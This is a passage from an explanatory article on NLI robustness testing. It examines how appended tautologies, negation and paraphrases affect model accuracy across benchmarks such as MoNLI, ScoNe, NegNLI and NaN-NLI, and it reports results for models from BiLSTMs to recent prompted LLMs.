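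In the overlap errors, the model tended to answer "entailment" for unrelated sentences that shared many words, and "neutral" for entailment pairs that shared very few. The negation errors were mostly those one would expect from the shortcuts in the training data. For example, one premise says that enthusiasm for the Broadway production of *The Lion King* is dwindling, and the hypothesis says that people no longer attend it enthusiastically. The right label is entailment, but the model answered "contradiction".

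Sorting errors in this way only suggests causes. The model might have got the *Lion King* pair wrong even if the hypothesis had contained no negation. To find out whether a feature causes errors, a tester has to add it to pairs without changing anything that affects the label. In 2017, Jia and Liang similarly tested reading comprehension by adding a distracting sentence to the end of each passage. In NLI an extra sentence can easily change the label, so Naik and colleagues needed one that couldn't.

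### Why the labels stay the same

Call the premise *p*, the hypothesis *h* and the added clause *t*. Each label depends only on the situations in which *p* and *h* are true:

- entailment: *h* is true in every situation where *p* is true
- contradiction: *h* is false in every situation where *p* is true
- neutral: where *p* is true, *h* is true in some situations and false in others

A tautology is a statement that is true in every situation. If *t* is a tautology, "*p* and *t*" is true in exactly the same situations as *p* alone, because *t* never rules any of them out. In symbols,

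p ∧ t ≡ p and h ∧ t ≡ h.

Replacing either sentence with its longer version therefore does not change which of the three definitions the pair meets, so the label must stay the same.

The clause needs to be a tautology, especially if it goes on the hypothesis. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", but it doesn't entail "There are animals outdoors and their owner is nearby", so adding that clause changes the label to neutral. Adding the same clause to the premise doesn't change the label, because the dogs are still in the field.

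Treating "true is true" as another claim that needs support could lead a model to answer "neutral" when the clause is in the hypothesis, but not when it is in the premise.

### The three constructions

Naik and colleagues built three test sets from tautologies. Here is what each does to the pair about the dogs:

| Test set | Changed sentence |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | Hypothesis: There are animals outdoors and true is true. |
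| Negation | Hypothesis: There are animals outdoors and false is not true. |
| Length mismatch | Premise: Two dogs are running through a field and true is true (with the clause five times in all). |

The "word overlap" set is misleadingly named, because it lowers the overlap. All four words of the hypothesis "Two dogs are running" occur in the premise, so the overlap is 100%. Adding four words to the hypothesis that the premise doesn't contain lowers the overlap to 50%. The HANS test set instead uses pairs with high overlap.

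The length mismatch test adds 20 words to the premise, nearly doubling its length for a typical MNLI example. It leaves the hypothesis unchanged, so it can't lower the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise.

The suite also has three sets without added clauses, which involve antonyms, simple reasoning about quantities, and a typing error in the hypothesis. Nie and Bansal's model got 15.1%, 21.2% and 51.1% of these right, respectively.

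### How much of the fall comes from "not"?

These results cover three of the six models on the matched half of the data. The BiLSTM is a simple baseline network that processes each sentence in both directions.

| Model | Original pairs | "and true is true" | "and false is not true" | Long premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | 74.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% | 48.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 73.7% | 58.3% | 52.4% | 63.7% |
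| BiLSTM | 70.2% | 57.0% | 51.4% | 49.7% |

The negated clause lowered scores the most, but most of that loss also occurred with a clause that contained no negation. This suggests that the loss was not mainly due to models treating "not" as a sign of contradiction. Nie and Bansal's model fell from 74.2 to 39.5 with the negated clause, a loss of 34.7 points, and to 47.2 with "and true is true", a loss of 27.0 points. The second loss was 78% as large as the first. Across all six models, this figure ranged from 50% to 86%.

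Some of the remaining 7.7 points may have causes other than "not", because the negated clause also contains the word "false" and is one word longer. The two clauses can't differ only in "not", because deleting it from "false is not true" leaves a false statement.

The types of error are further evidence against the simple explanation. If "not" had acted as a sign of contradiction, the models should have wrongly answered "contradiction" more often. Naik and colleagues found that every model wrongly answered "neutral" more often on the negation set, with no such increase for "contradiction".

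Appending "and true is true" had the same effect. For Chen and colleagues' model, wrong "neutral" answers rose from 33% to 85% of errors, and from about 9% to 35% of all pairs, while other errors became less common. Nie and Bansal's model was an exception, where the share of errors rose only from 33% to 43%.

Naik and colleagues argue that the models relied on shared words to recognise entailment and fell back on "neutral" when the overlap dropped. The models may instead have treated the clause as an extra claim that the premise didn't support. Both explanations predict more "neutral" answers on the word overlap set, so we can't use that set to choose between them.

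### Later fine-tuned models

Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, ran the same sets on three models from 2018 and 2019, all fine-tuned on MNLI. The matched results were:

| Model | Original pairs | "and true is true" | "and false is not true" | Long premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 64.3% | 59.0% | 87.5% |
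| XLNet | 89.2% | 71.0% | 60.0% | 87.2% |
| BERT | 86.0% | 61.2% | 57.3% | 83.7% |

A long premise no longer lowered these models' accuracy much, but adding a single clause to the hypothesis still lowered it by between 18 and 31 points. RoBERTa was nearly 16 points more accurate than Nie and Bansal's model on the original pairs, but adding "and true is true" reduced its accuracy by almost as much as it reduced that model's. As in 2018, the clause without negation caused most of the loss seen with the negated clause.

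Aspillaga and colleagues then varied the number of copies of "and true is true" from one to five. The number of copies in the premise made no real difference to XLNet's accuracy. In the hypothesis, one copy lowered its accuracy by about 20 points, but each further copy raised it, and with five copies it was nearly back to its original score. The other two models behaved similarly.

This is hard to explain by overlap. One copy reduces the overlap of "Two dogs are running" from 100% to 50%, and five copies reduce it to 17%, so five should do more harm. Perhaps a clause that occurs five times is easier to recognise as filler, though Aspillaga and colleagues didn't test that.

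The models also failed in different ways. On both sets that change the hypothesis, BERT and XLNet mainly labelled entailed pairs as neutral, while RoBERTa mainly labelled neutral pairs as entailed. None of them mainly answered "contradiction", even when the clause contained "not".

### Is the test fair?

People don't normally write sentences like "There are animals outdoors and true is true". The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that people expect what a speaker says to be relevant and informative, so a reader might look for a hidden point in the extra clause. If the sentences confused people too, we could learn little about the models from their errors.

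Naik and colleagues checked whether the added clauses affect people's answers by asking three annotators to label pairs from the changed sets. Their labels matched the official ones for 91% of the word overlap pairs and 85% of the length mismatch pairs. Agreement on ordinary MNLI pairs is similar, so the clauses seem to cause people little trouble. The researchers also examined 100 of the changed examples and found only two that were ungrammatical, neither because of the added clause. They don't give an agreement figure for the negation set, but it would be surprising if "and false is not true" were much more confusing.

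A harder objection is that a fine-tuned model has probably never seen a hypothesis ending in "and true is true", so its errors may only show that it does badly on unfamiliar text. But Aspillaga and colleagues' results show that unfamiliar text alone isn't enough to cause a large fall. A premise with five copies of the clause is at least as unfamiliar as a hypothesis with one, yet RoBERTa's score fell by only 2.5 points on such premises. Unfamiliarity may still matter in the hypothesis, which is usually short, and further training helped one of the 2018 models only with the exact clause it had trained on.

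The drops in accuracy are therefore good evidence that these models didn't work out the label from the meaning of the two sentences alone. But they are a poor guide to how often a model would fail on ordinary text, where extra clauses are seldom tautologies.

### Prompted models

The objection about unfamiliar text is weaker for prompted models, which haven't necessarily been trained on MNLI's style of hypothesis. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) added one of six negated clauses to the hypothesis in each of 3,000 MNLI pairs. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and Llama 3 70B's fell from 74.5% to 59.7%. When GPT-4 was asked to reason step by step, its accuracy still fell from 81.3% to 58.3%.

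Flaws in the test account for some of this drop. One of the six clauses, "and history never change", is ungrammatical and arguably false. Another, "and nothing comes from nothing", is at best debatable. If both were false, every hypothesis containing either would also be false, and the right answer would be "contradiction" whatever the original label. About a third of the pairs contain one of these clauses, and two thirds of those originally had a label other than "contradiction", so up to 22% of the test could be mislabelled. GPT-4 lost 31.3 points, so at least nine must have another cause. The doubtful clauses may also help explain why GPT-4, unlike the models from 2018, answered "contradiction" more often on this set.

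Yuan and colleagues also placed five copies of harmless clauses such as "and red is red" at the start or end of the premise or hypothesis. GPT-4 scored 79.7% with the copies at the end of the premise and 71.2% with them at the end of the hypothesis. These scores should probably be compared with its 81.3% with step-by-step reasoning, because the average over the four positions matches its result in that setting. Six of the eight models did worst when the clauses were in the hypothesis. Gemini-Pro, one of the exceptions, scored 50.7% with the clauses at the start of the premise and over 55% with them in every other position.

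Results on Naik and colleagues' own sets are scarce for models released since 2025, and the evidence comes from related tests. In *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025) tested seven models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, on yes-or-no questions about what followed from short texts. They put tautologies such as "True is not false" before the premises. Average accuracy stayed between 73% and 74%, with or without the additions. The prompt warned the models about irrelevant details, which will have made the task easier.

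Tautologies did cause trouble when the same models translated the text into formal logic for a theorem prover. Many versions of the notation have no symbols for "true" and "false", so the models produced formulas the prover couldn't process.

Average accuracy can hold steady while individual answers change. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put long strings of nonsense words before exam questions, a different task from NLI. GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of questions fell by only 2.1 points overall, but on the worst-affected tenth it fell by 26 points, after a correction for chance variation. Gains on other questions offset much of the loss. The same could be true of RoBERTa's apparently good result with long premises. Its accuracies of 90.0% and 87.5% are compatible with anything from 2.5% to 22.5% of the pairs switching between right and wrong.

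Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, counted the switches directly. They took logic problems in which several premises make a conclusion true, false or unknown, the equivalent of NLI's three labels. Then they changed either the conclusion or the premises in ways that preserve the answer. There were three kinds of change to the conclusion, with 200 cases of each: adding "and" with something true, adding "or" with something false (for example, that five times five equals one), and adding a double negation. The premise changes included reordering, repetition and an irrelevant extra premise. These are the flip rates:

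| Model | Conclusion changed | Premises changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 19.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29.7% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.2% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 32.2% | 15.9% |
| o4-mini | 26.3% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 40.2% | 21.9% |

Every model was again more sensitive to changes in the sentence it had to judge. Some flips may be random, since a model can give different answers to the same question. But random flips should affect both columns about equally, so they can't explain the difference.

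The figures combine adding "and" plus a true statement with the other changes to the conclusion. GPT-5.2 flipped on 39.2% of 600 cases, or 235, and double negation can account for at most 200 of these. At least 35 of the 400 cases with an added clause must therefore have flipped, and the true number is probably much higher. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet are well behind the best models of late 2026, and these problems are harder than MNLI's, so the rates don't show how often a current model would change its answer when "and true is true" is added. Prompting with worked examples that included the reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's flip rate over the whole suite from 26.8% to 18.6%.

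## Negation that changes the answer

Adding "and false is not true" to a sentence doesn't change its meaning, so the right answer stays the same. Negating the sentence's own claim often changes the answer, and a tester writing a directional test has to know the new one. A simple rule gives the new answer when the hypothesis is negated, but not when the premise is.

### What happens to the labels

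The exact denial of a hypothesis *h*, "not *h*", is true precisely when *h* is false. If the premise *p* entails *h*, then "not *h*" is false whenever *p* is true, so replacing *h* with "not *h*" turns the entailment into a contradiction. Likewise, the replacement turns a contradiction into an entailment. A neutral pair stays neutral, because *p* doesn't determine whether *h* is true and so doesn't determine whether "not *h*" is true.

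With the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", this gives:

| Hypothesis | Label | Denial | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | There are no animals outdoors. | contradiction |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | The pets are not sitting on a couch. | entailment |
| The dogs are puppies. | neutral | The dogs are not puppies. | neutral |

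Negating the premise is different. The original label describes only the situations in which *p* is true, while "not *p*" is true in all the others. The old label therefore doesn't determine the new one:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Label after negating the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben owns a dog. | Ben owns an animal. | entailment | neutral |
| The door is open. | The door is not shut. | entailment | contradiction |
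| Ben is in Paris. | Ben is in Rome. | contradiction | neutral |
| The door is open. | The door is shut. | contradiction | entailment |
| Ben owns an animal. | Ben is tall. | neutral | neutral |
| Ben owns an animal. | Ben owns a dog. | neutral | contradiction |
| Ben owns an animal. | Ben owns no dog. | neutral | entailment |

Two combinations are missing from the table. An entailment can't stay an entailment, because a hypothesis that followed from both *p* and "not *p*" would be true in every situation. For a similar reason, a contradiction can't stay a contradiction. Testers can therefore catch some errors without labels. If a model answers "entailment" for both a premise and its negation, at least one answer must be wrong, unless the hypothesis is a tautology.

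There is also a rule for negating both sentences, called contraposition:

p ⊨ h if and only if ¬h ⊨ ¬p,

where ⊨ means "entails" and ¬ means "not". If *h* is true wherever *p* is, then *p* has to be false wherever *h* is false. So "Ben owns no animal" entails "Ben owns no dog". The two sentences have to change places. Without the swap, the pair would run from "Ben owns no dog" to "Ben owns no animal", which doesn't follow, since Ben might own a cat.

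Contraposition preserves whether a pair is an entailment, but not whether a non-entailed pair is neutral or a contradiction. For example, "Ben is in Paris" contradicts "Ben is in Rome", but "Ben is not in Rome" is neutral towards "Ben is not in Paris".

### Scope, and a looser kind of contradiction

These rules all assume that the negation applies to the whole sentence. In English, "not" often applies to only part of it, and linguists call that part the scope of the negation.

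Suppose the premise is "Half of the guests danced" and the hypothesis is "Some of the guests danced". A program that negates the verb in the hypothesis produces "Some of the guests did not dance". The premise entails that sentence too, so a test that labels it a contradiction would mark a correct answer wrong. The negation of the original hypothesis is "None of the guests danced".

The position of "not" matters too. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong et al., 2022) uses the premise "She didn't promise to help him". This premise contradicts "She promised to help him" but is neutral towards "She promised not to help him", because she may have promised nothing.

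Some sentences and their negations appear to entail the same thing. "Sam stopped smoking" and "Sam did not stop smoking" both suggest that Sam used to smoke, since people usually take the second sentence to deny only the stopping.

Software can handle the simpler cases. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) wrote rules that add or remove "not", "n't" or "never" at the main verb of a Wikipedia sentence. Of the 100 results they checked, 96 correctly reversed the meaning. They also tried Llama 2 and GPT-4, but both models kept making other edits that preserved the original meaning. Rezaei and Blanco suspect that training models to be truthful makes them less likely to turn a fact into a falsehood.

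SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same scene, so the hypothesis "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradicts the premise "A boat sank in the Pacific". By the rule for hypotheses, the denial "No boat sank in the Atlantic" should follow from the premise. It doesn't, because a second boat may have sunk there. The original hypothesis is assumed to be about the boat in the premise, while the denial is about all boats. To keep the same boat in both sentences, the tester would have to write "The boat did not sink in the Atlantic".

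Entailment pairs are a safer starting point for negation tests. If the premise entails the hypothesis, the hypothesis's exact negation is false whenever the premise is true, however many objects the sentences could refer to.

### General and specific words

An apple is a fruit, so "Maria ate an apple" entails "Maria ate a fruit". By contraposition, "Maria ate no fruit" entails "Maria ate no apples". Without negation, the inference runs from the specific word to the general one, and under negation it runs the other way. Linguists call a position in a sentence upward monotone if it allows the first kind of inference and downward monotone if it allows the second. A second negation around the first restores the original direction, so "It is not true that Maria ate no apples" entails "It is not true that Maria ate no fruit".

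Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts built a test set called MoNLI around this reversal in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020). They took sentences from SNLI and replaced a noun with a more general or more specific one from WordNet, a database of word meanings, to make pairs that are either entailment or neutral. Negation doesn't affect the replaced noun in one part of the set, while in the other "not" applies to it, as in "The man does not own a dog" and "The man does not own a mammal", which is neutral. The sentences stay close to SNLI's own, so errors by a model trained on SNLI are unlikely to come from unfamiliar words or grammar.

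Geiger and colleagues tested four models trained only on SNLI. All four did about as well on the pairs without negation as on SNLI, but scored well below chance on the negated pairs. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) gives BERT's accuracy on the negated pairs as 2.2%.

Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so a model that scores near zero has to be systematically wrong. Ignoring "not" would have that effect, because every label in the negated part is the opposite of what it would be without the negation. A model that correctly treats a dog as a mammal but ignores "not" will get every negated pair wrong.

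### Negations that are present but irrelevant

A model could do well on MoNLI by reversing its answer whenever it encounters the word "not". Jingyuan She and three other researchers built *ScoNe* (2023) to catch this. It extends MoNLI with sets of six related pairs, in which the negation sometimes applies to the key word and sometimes doesn't. The following set works in the same way:

| Negation | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
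|---|---|---|---|
| none | Tom owns a dog. | Tom owns an animal. | entailment |
| one, irrelevant | Tom, who is not rich, owns a dog. | Tom, who is not rich, owns an animal. | entailment |
| two, both irrelevant | Tom, who is not rich and not married, owns a dog. | Tom, who is not rich and not married, owns an animal. | entailment |
| two that cancel out | It is not true that Tom does not own a dog. | It is not true that Tom does not own an animal. | entailment |
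| one, relevant | Tom does not own a dog. | Tom does not own an animal. | neutral |
| one relevant, one irrelevant | Tom, who is not rich, does not own a dog. | Tom, who is not rich, does not own an animal. | neutral |

An average score on ScoNe is easy to misread because a model that ignores every negation still gets four of the six pairs right if it knows how the nouns are related. Scores on the two suites together are more informative than either score alone. The last two rows of the next table are from Tan and Blanco, who trained both models on SNLI.

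| Strategy or model | ScoNe | Negated part of MoNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore every "not" | 67% | 0% |
| Reverse the answer if there is any "not" | 50% | 100% |
| Reverse the answer if the number of "not"s is odd | 67% | 100% |
| BERT-large | 62.8% | 6.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 64.4% | 6.0% |

Both models come very close to ignoring negation. Their scores don't fit the shortcut of answering "contradiction" whenever "not" appears. Neither suite contains any contradictions, so if "contradiction" counts as a wrong answer, a model using that shortcut would get only the pairs without negation right, which make up about 17% of ScoNe. If "contradiction" and "neutral" count as the same answer, it would get about half of the negated MoNLI pairs right instead of 6%. The shortcut may still affect these models on other text, but in these suites both sentences of a pair contain the same negations and differ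 by only one noun.

She and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on other NLI datasets did poorly on ScoNe, even when those datasets were meant to teach reasoning about negation. Tan and Blanco cite 65.8% for one such RoBERTa model and 64.0% for text-davinci-003, a prompted model from OpenAI's InstructGPT series. Both scores are close to what a model would get by ignoring negation. InstructGPT did well, however, when asked to continue short narratives that involved the same kind of reasoning. The model therefore had some ability to handle negation but did not apply it when asked whether one sentence followed from another.

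Models learn the pattern quickly when fine-tuned on it. Tan and Blanco fine-tuned BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on ScoNe's own 6,012 training examples, and both then scored at least 93.5% on each of the six kinds of pair, so models of this design can represent the rule. But ScoNe mostly uses the word "not" and only tests swaps between general and specific words, so these scores are weak evidence of how the models would handle other negations.

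### Negation in ordinary NLI pairs

Md Mosharaf Hossain and five other researchers built a broader suite in 2020, now known as NegNLI. They had found that existing NLI datasets contained few negations, and that deleting these often didn't change the label. According to Rezaei and Blanco, Hossain's group took 500 pairs from each of three datasets: SNLI, MNLI and RTE, an older and smaller collection. They made three new versions of each pair by negating the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, which gave 4,500 new pairs. They labelled every new pair by hand because negating a premise doesn't determine the label. In one pair, "They watched me constantly for weeks" entails "They did not leave me on my own for weeks".

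Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, call a negation "important" if removing it changes the correct answer. They applied this definition to eight datasets for tasks other than NLI. The closest to NLI was QNLI, where a model decides whether a text answers a question, and 97.7% of the negations they examined in it were unimportant. RoBERTa's F1 score on QNLI was 0.92 for examples with unimportant negations and 0.67 for those with important ones. F1 combines the share of a model's predictions of a label that are right with the share of that label's examples it finds. The 0.67 comes from only about 20 examples, but RoBERTa also did worse on important negations in the four other datasets that had both kinds.

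Truong, Cohn and colleagues built NaN-NLI to test harder negations than a "not" at the main verb. The suite focuses on negation that applies to only part of a clause. In "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed", the "not" applies to "for the first time", and she did feel betrayed. They collected such sentences from a grammar of English and wrote about five hypotheses for each, changing as few words as possible. The suite has 258 pairs from 48 premises. Two of the researchers labelled the pairs, with an agreement of 0.86 (kappa), and then settled their disagreements.

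Truong and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, on their own suite, on the part of NegNLI that comes from MNLI, and on ordinary MNLI pairs that contain a negation. The F1 scores were:

| Label | Ordinary MNLI pairs with negation | NegNLI, MNLI part | NaN-NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.917 | 0.718 | 0.664 |
| Entailment | 0.834 | 0.656 | 0.648 |
| Neutral | 0.780 | 0.651 | 0.207 |
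| All | 0.862 | 0.676 | 0.580 |

The model did much worse when negation affected the label, so a tester who saw only the first column could have wrongly concluded that it handled negation well. On NaN-NLI, most of its errors were "entailment" answers, probably because the two sentences in each pair share nearly all their words. It labelled every hypothesis correctly for only 12 of the 48 premises. Further training on NegNLI raised that number to 14 and the overall F1 to 0.629.

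After this training, the error rate depended heavily on the type of negation:

| Type | Example | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" with a quantity | not all, not one | 56% |
| "Not" with a negative adjective | not unattractive | 42% |
| "Not" with "even" or "only" | Not even Ed approved of the plan. | 26% |
| "Not" with a prepositional phrase | Not for the first time, ... | 7% |
| "Not" contrasting two alternatives | leaving not on Friday but on Saturday | 0% |

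The zero in the last row is surprising, because BERT had so much trouble with "Ana, but not Ben, is a baker". However, NaN-NLI has only a handful of examples of each type, while LoNLI has a thousand per template.

Some of NaN-NLI's labels are doubtful. One pair has the premise "Not two years ago this company was ranked in the top ten" and the hypothesis that the company was ranked there one year ago. Truong and colleagues label this pair a contradiction and count the model's answer, "neutral", as an error. But "not two years ago" means less than two years ago, which leaves open whether it was one year ago. Another premise says that not one, not two, but three of them made the mistake. The hypothesis "One of them did not make the mistake" is labelled a contradiction, but "them" could be a group of ten, including some who did not make the mistake. By the suite's definition of contradiction,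 both pairs should be neutral. The suite has only 44 neutral pairs, so a few such labels could account for a noticeable part of the very low neutral score.

### Did larger models do better?

Later, *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested prompted models from two open families, GPT-Neo and OPT, with between 125 million and about 6.7 billion parameters. On the NLI suites, size made almost no difference, and the largest model often did worse than smaller ones. The researchers also tested two much larger models, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions.

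| Test set | Labels | GPT-J, 6 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | InstructGPT | InstructGPT with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegNLI, SNLI part | 3 | 31.6% | 26.7% | 64.0% | 67.3% |
| NegNLI, MNLI part | 3 | 27.5% | 35.9% | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| NegNLI, RTE part | 2 | 21.1% | 52.5% | 76.7% | 80.7% |
| NaN-NLI | 3 | 29.8% | 46.9% | 64.7% | 68.2% |
| MoNLI, negated part | 2 | 50.0% | 54.0% | 47.0% | 40.0% |

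The hint told the model that the question required reasoning about negation.

GPT-3 is nearly 30 times the size of GPT-J, but it did little better than chance on any of these sets. Its 46.9% on NaN-NLI is only slightly above the 45.3% that a model would score by always answering "contradiction". These results are poor evidence about negation in particular, because a model that can't do NLI at all will also fail the version with negation. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues point out that earlier work had found such models to be close to chance on ordinary NLI too when they had no worked examples.

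Another test in the same study avoids this problem. The researchers asked the models to complete sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ...", a task close to what language models train on. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to wrongly give a completion, such as "painkiller", that would have been right without the negation.

Instruction training helped far more than model size on the NLI sets, except on MoNLI, where the hint lowered InstructGPT's score to 40%. The researchers suggest that InstructGPT had learned that dogs are animals and then applied the same inference under negation, where it no longer holds. InstructGPT's successor, ChatGPT, made this mistake in an explanation printed in the paper. But ChatGPT did well in a small trial on difficult examples from the suites, and the researchers warned that their findings might not hold for newer models.

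### Results from 2026

Tan and Blanco used MoNLI and ScoNe again in September 2026 to study which kinds of negation are most useful for training. Earlier work had concentrated on "not", "n't" and "never", so they also included affixal negation, which uses a prefix or suffix ("unhappy", "careless"), and phrases such as "no longer". In their training task, taken from Rezaei and Blanco, the model is given one sentence from Wikipedia and predicts whether the next one contains a negation.

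Training on affixal negation helped most on CondaQA, a question-answering test about negation, where it raised RoBERTa-large's score from 54.1% to 68.0%. Training on single words instead raised the score to 65.2%.

The results on the NLI suites are much weaker. On the negated part of MoNLI, accuracy rose from 6.0% to at best 19.5% for BERT-large and 21.5% for RoBERTa-large. Tan and Blanco report these as relative gains of more than 200%, but both models were still far below chance. Affixal negation didn't produce either of these best scores, and on ScoNe it lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 64.4% to 61.7%.

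They also prompted three small models: Qwen2 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion. On the negated part of MoNLI, these scored between 43.5% and 49.5% before the extra training and no more than 51.0% after it, about what guessing would achieve. The larger Llama improved on ScoNe from 53.4% to 64.4%, but this is still below the two thirds that a model could get by ignoring negation, so the gain may have come entirely from pairs in which negation made no difference.

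Although the study is recent, its models date from 2018 to 2024, and the prompted ones are very small by current standards, so the results don't show how a leading 2026 model would do on either suite.

These results are also all for English. She and her colleagues expect quite different results in languages that negate with an ending on the verb. In 2021, Mareike Hartmann and six other researchers built a multilingual set of NLI pairs with and without negation, which could be used to test this.

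In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4-mini, on inferences with "probably", "might" and "must". They gave each model a premise such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party" and asked whether it is true that Savir might be there. They then asked whether it is false, which reverses the correct answer. A model that always answers "yes" gets half of such questions right, so the researchers scored each model by the lower of its accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and its accuracy on those whose answer is "no". Only 9 of the 29 beat chance.

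Most of the models favoured one answer whatever the question, even when it contained no negation, so negation isn't the main cause of the low scores. However, accuracy differed by up to 64 points between questions with the same meaning, depending on whether they used a prefix ("incorrect") or the word "not" ("not correct"). Part of that gap may arise because "Is it not correct that Savir might be at the party?" can sound like an invitation to say yes, as Hasan and colleagues acknowledge.

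*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on question answering by adding "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six datasets, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In the six open models, repetition was more common when the model had been more confident in its first answer. Among the Gemma 3 models, the rate fell from 61% at 4 billion parameters to 37% at 27 billion. These results are a reason to check whether an NLI model that confidently answers "entailment" gives the same answer when the hypothesis is replaced by its exact denial. They don't show how often that happens, because the denial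 has one correct label, which the model picks from a short list, whereas a negated question has countless correct answers and the model has to produce one. Questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" are also odd enough that a model might treat the "not" as a mistake.

Negation can affect a model without changing its answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on completing phrases such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ...". It compared the probabilities of two answers, one right for the negated phrase and the other right for the phrase without "not". The right answer had the higher probability in 92% to 97% of cases without the negation but in only 45% to 58% with it. Yet in at least 95% of cases, adding the negation shifted the probabilities towards the right answer, often by too little to change which answer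 ranked first. The same could happen in NLI, where a tester who records only the predicted label would miss the shift.

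## Rewording the premise or the hypothesis

A paraphrase can replace almost every word of a premise or hypothesis and should leave the right answer unchanged, so rewording can be used as an invariance test. Models sometimes fail it. Cho and colleagues found an SNLI pair that GPT-4 correctly labelled neutral in its original wording but labelled entailment after a paraphrase. The premise doesn't show that the man it describes is performing, since he could be playing at home.

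A tester can prove that adding a tautology such as "and true is true" to the premise or hypothesis leaves the label unchanged. No such proof exists for paraphrases in general, so the tester has to check that each one preserves the label, and the results depend heavily on how strict that check is.

### When a rewording keeps the label

A rewording can safely replace the original if both are true in exactly the same situations, that is, if each entails the other. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) describes a practical test for this, in which annotators ask whether any possible evidence could support one wording but not the other. "A is 20% better than B" and "A is approximately 20% better than B" fail the test, because a result of 21% supports only the second.

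Many paraphrases are less exact than this check demands. They are slightly weaker than the original, meaning true in more situations, or slightly stronger, meaning true in fewer. Whether that matters depends on the label and on which sentence the tester has changed. If "20%" means exactly 20%, then changing it to "about 20%" weakens a sentence, and the reverse change strengthens it:

| Change | Label that always survives | Example of a label that changes |
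|---|---|---|
| Weaker hypothesis | entailment | With the premise "A is 21% better than B", contradiction becomes entailment. |
| Stronger hypothesis | contradiction | With the same premise, entailment becomes contradiction. |
| Weaker premise | neutral | With the hypothesis "A is 20% better than B", entailment becomes neutral. |
| Stronger premise | entailment and contradiction | With the same hypothesis, neutral becomes entailment. |

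Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, illustrate their test set with a pair that shifts in this way. In the original premise, the cost of security at a G8 summit "is expected to top $150 million", and in the reworded one it "will top" that sum. The new premise is stronger, and the hypothesis that security will probably cost more than $150 million still follows from it, so the label stays the same. Without "probably" in the hypothesis, the label would arguably have changed from neutral to entailment.

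Testers who accept near-equivalent paraphrases have to check the label of every new pair, but insisting on exact equivalence would rule out some usable paraphrases.

### Three test designs

Verma and colleagues had people check rewordings written by a language model. In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) used the model they were testing to check the rewordings. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) had people write the rewordings. They studied two tasks related to NLI in which a model judges what is more or less likely.

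| | Verma and colleagues | Arakelyan and colleagues | Srikanth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | RTE, two labels | MNLI, SNLI and ANLI, three labels | Defeasible and abductive NLI, two answers |
| Writer of the rewordings | a language model | a language model | mainly crowdworkers |
| Checker | crowdworkers, then the researchers | the tested model | one of the researchers |
| Rewordings per problem | usually one | five | about eight |
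| Main measure | flip rate | share of pairs with at least one flip | chance that two wordings are both right or both wrong |

The three measures are not interchangeable, and the same model can look quite different on each.

### P̂aRTE

Verma and colleagues call their test set P̂aRTE. They started from the 2,400 test pairs of the first three RTE collections and had a language model write three rewordings of every premise and every hypothesis, 14,400 sentences in all. Many were almost identical to the originals, so the researchers measured the overlap with the Jaccard index,

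J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where A and B are the sets of words in the two sentences. They dropped rewordings with an index above 0.75, which left 2,449. Crowdworkers then marked grammatical errors and rated from 0 to 100 how closely each rewording matched the original's meaning. Only 1,350 were grammatical and scored above 75, so people rejected about 45% of the rewordings that differed noticeably from the original.

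The 1,350 sentences gave 1,178 reworded pairs. The researchers read these pairs and removed another 52 because the original label might no longer be correct. They removed 3% of the pairs with a reworded premise, 5% of those with a reworded hypothesis and 8% of those with both. Of the 1,126 pairs that remained, 402 have a reworded premise, 602 a reworded hypothesis and 122 both.

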